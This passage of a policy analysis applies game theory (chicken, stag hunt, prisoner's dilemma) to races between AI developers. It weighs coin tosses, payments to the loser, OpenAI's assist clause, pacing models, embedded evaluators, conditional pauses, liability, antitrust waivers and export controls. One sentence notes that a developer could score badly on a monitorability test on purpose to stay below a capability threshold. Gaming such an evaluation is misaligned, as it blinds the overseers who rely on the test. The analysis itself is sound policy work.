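If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be twice as large. A large enough penalty works in all three games, so it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which game the competitors are playing. But someone has to be able to impose it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law could bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but no higher authority can impose a penalty on the United States and China.

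### A coin toss that both drivers can see

In chicken, the drivers can toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, which raises each driver's average payoff from −0.1 to 0. No one has to enforce the result, because the driver who loses the toss knows that the other will go straight and that refusing to swerve would mean a crash.

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A random device gives each player an instruction, and each does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs.

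A mediator who gives instructions privately can sometimes do better than a coin toss. In the table's AI version of chicken, suppose the mediator tells both developers to pause 38% of the time and otherwise picks one at random to race. A developer told to pause doesn't know what its rival was told. It can infer a 45% chance that the rival is racing, which is just enough to deter it from racing too.

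| How the developers decide | Average payoff for each | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random | −0.65 | 6.5% |
| Public coin toss | −0.5 | 5% |
| Private instructions | −0.31 | 3.1% |
| Enforced joint pause | 0 | 0% |

These devices work only if the game is chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a developer that lost the toss would race anyway, because racing against its rival is better for it than pausing alone. A race between AI companies also lasts for years, so a loser could demand another toss. Even in a game of chicken, a board seems unlikely to stake a trillion-dollar company on a coin toss.

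### Sharing the prize or stepping aside

A more plausible approach is to make losing less bad, for example by requiring the winner to pay the loser part of its gains. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken above, an average payment of more than 0.45 turns the game into harmony, in which each side prefers to pause whatever the other does. That is less than half the 0.95 needed to leave the winner and the loser equally well off.

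Collecting the money is difficult because a company or country with a decisive lead might refuse to pay. Money also does little to reassure a government that fears domination. A joint project avoids these problems because the partners build and own one system together, so none of them can win or lose alone. But it concentrates power. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a single dominant project wouldn't have to worry about more ruthless competitors, but that a specific group of people would then be making the decisions for everyone. A joint project also does nothing about competitors who stay outside it.

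In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a leading rival and start assisting it, which could also settle who yields. According to the clause, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. The promise raises S because the company that yields gets to help build the system.

Unlike a coin toss, this rule depends on something the competitors can influence. If the slower car always has to swerve, both drivers have a reason to buy faster cars. The companies would also have to agree on who was ahead, which is hard because their best systems are often secret.

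It is unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires its new for-profit corporation (the PBC) to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles without repeating the promise. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

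Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The documents don't fully support that claim, because the new principles don't withdraw the charter, and the agreement with California can end only if both sides consent in writing. But OpenAI may be obliged only to publish the promise, not to keep it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to confirm that it is still committed and explain how it would carry out the promise. Until OpenAI does, a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

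### Can profit alone slow a race?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research is there a danger of a disaster, which could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β.

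The firms can race forever, or they can "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster in a race that starts from a safe position.

| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Which equilibria exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
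| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In this report's terms, which the paper doesn't use, the top row is deadlock, because both firms earn more when both race than when both pace themselves. The middle row is a stag hunt. The bottom row is close to harmony, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. None of the rows is chicken, because a second racer that is level with the first adds no danger.

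Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle row, with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly level with safety research. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the firm per unit of its current profit. If it slows down and lets its rival catch up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and, by the same formulas, about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. The leader therefore risks 0.005 to gain about 0.025, and should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to follow. A firm with a larger lead would have more to lose.

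Two firms can more easily keep an agreement to slow down if the danger is greater, safety research is faster or the firms are more patient. They can also sustain the agreement by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, cheating becomes the better choice once the hidden lead is large enough to raise the cheat's profit by about 84%. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) Both firms would still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but each would gain by cheating, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Letting outsiders see unreleased models can restore the stag hunt.

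The model leaves out enmity between rivals and any decisive prize, which would make a hidden lead more tempting. Joint pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and a firm that dreads its rival's success might refuse. In his first essay on the subject, by contrast, Amodei promises a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but a country that is behind has less reason to accept those terms.

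### Checking that the others have slowed down

Verification lowers the payoff for racing while others pause (T), because a competitor that cheats has less time to build a lead before others respond. It also raises the payoff for pausing while others race (S), because a competitor that is pausing alone can resume sooner.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

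Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Nathan Labenz, the host of *Pick Your Poison*, says auditors have told him for years that their top priority is to be invited back. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, because users would expose a misleading report on a model's honesty within about two days of the model's release. His argument is good for released models but weak for the secret ones that matter most in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. He also worries about secret models, and argues that a slowdown should restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. Delaying releases would only widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see.

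Inspectors can also miss projects they don't know about. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing exactly who is ahead in a close race can make both sides less careful. It may therefore be safer for inspectors to report only whether a company has kept its promises.

President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it includes internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards, but no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord might provide some assurance if the competition is a stag hunt, but it would do little if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

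### "I will if you will"

A conditional pause takes effect only if the others pause too, so no competitor has to accept S. If both sides promise to pause on this condition, both pause, whereas two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels crash. In the game of chicken above, a rival facing a binding conditional promise can choose only between a joint pause, worth 0, and a joint race, worth −2.

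If one competitor refuses, the others race too, and the risk is 20% instead of the 5% it would have been if the others had yielded. At least one refusal also becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If each of five companies is independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all of them do is only 59%.

The companies also need to agree on what triggers the pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards for how capable AI may become relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold is or how a company would pass. One measure it suggests is perplexity, which shows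 how well a model predicts text. A company could be tempted to score badly on such a test on purpose to stay below the threshold.

### Making developers pay

Liability lowers the payoffs from racing, T and P, by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz prefers it to laws about how companies should train AI, since governments would be slow to correct mistakes in those laws. If an AI did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, Mowshowitz would hold the developer strictly liable, perhaps criminally, meaning that the developer would be liable even if it had been careful.

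Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest accidents because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 2% risk of an accident that would cost $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $2 billion, so it has a fifth of the incentive it should have. Liability gives no direct incentive to prevent human extinction, since no court would be left to award damages. It can therefore discourage extreme risks only indirectly, by punishing smaller accidents with the same causes.

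Compulsory insurance would help with one of the problems described earlier, that some developers doubt the danger. Insurers set premiums by their own estimate of the risk, so an optimistic company would have to pay now for a danger it didn't believe in. But insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Permission to agree

Mowshowitz thinks the easiest first step is an antitrust waiver that would let AI companies talk to each other, test each other's models and make safety agreements. A waiver wouldn't directly change any payoffs, but it may be enough in a stag hunt, where the companies mainly need to convince each other that they will slow down. In chicken, it would let them agree on who yields. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would help only if they could also enforce the agreement.

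*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption would make it easier to warn a rival about an attack, but an agreement to train models more slowly would probably need a broader one.

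A broader exemption could protect a cartel. Companies that agree to slow down spend less on training and may face less competition, so they might want a joint pause for reasons unrelated to safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Such motives wouldn't make the danger any less real, but they are a good reason to require government approval for each agreement and to have outsiders check what the companies do with the extra time.

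### A competitor who prefers ruin to defeat

Assurance doesn't move the king of the ashes in the drivers' game, who goes straight whatever the other driver does.

A penalty can still work. The king who rates a crash at −0.5 never gains more than 1 by going straight, so a penalty above 1 is enough. The same penalty deters an ordinary driver who expects the other to swerve. The king who hates the rival, and rates losing at −20 and a crash at −10, needs a penalty above 10 if the rival might go straight, but only above 1 if the rule reliably stops the rival too. Binding both sides is therefore especially important with such a competitor. The penalty also has to arrive before the ruin, because nobody will be left to enforce it afterwards.

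Denying a competitor chips can reduce the danger even if it still wants to race. Suppose the king who rates a crash at −0.5 has so few chips that its project has only a 10% chance of being finished, and that an unfinished project has the same effect as swerving. The king still prefers to race, but it now gains at most 0.1 from racing, so a penalty just above that would stop it. Even without a penalty, the king is much less dangerous.

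Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. Anthropic also argues that computing power is the most important ingredient in AI development and that democracies have a substantial lead in it. Both statements come from a company that would benefit if its Chinese rivals fell behind. Smuggling, better algorithms and Chinese-made chips could all make export controls less effective. Nor can export controls restrain a reckless competitor in the United States, which only the American government could do.

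Governments and companies can also exclude a competitor from markets, investment or shared research. Anthropic, for example, refuses to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Exclusion is a strong threat to a competitor that wants to be rich, but not to one that cares only about beating a rival. A competitor that has already been excluded from everything also has nothing left to lose by racing.

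Coercion can start a new game of chicken. If a government threatens to attack a project and the target threatens war in return, each wants the other to back down and both fear a clash, as when states threaten each other with sabotage. A known king of the ashes would win that game. Withholding something from the target is therefore safer than threatening to attack it, because the decision to escalate is left to the target.

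In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. With reserves running down, Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger country rather than accept its terms. A competitor cut off from new chips may likewise decide that it has to act soon, because it expects to fall further behind each year as its existing chips age.

The alternative is to make defeat less terrible. A king who came to rate losing at −9 instead of −20 would prefer it to a crash, as an ordinary driver does. The guarantee of independence that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising favoured could have this effect, if the losing country believed it. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes the hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. These policies work against each other, because the controls make China more likely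 to lose and may also convince it that losing would be worse.
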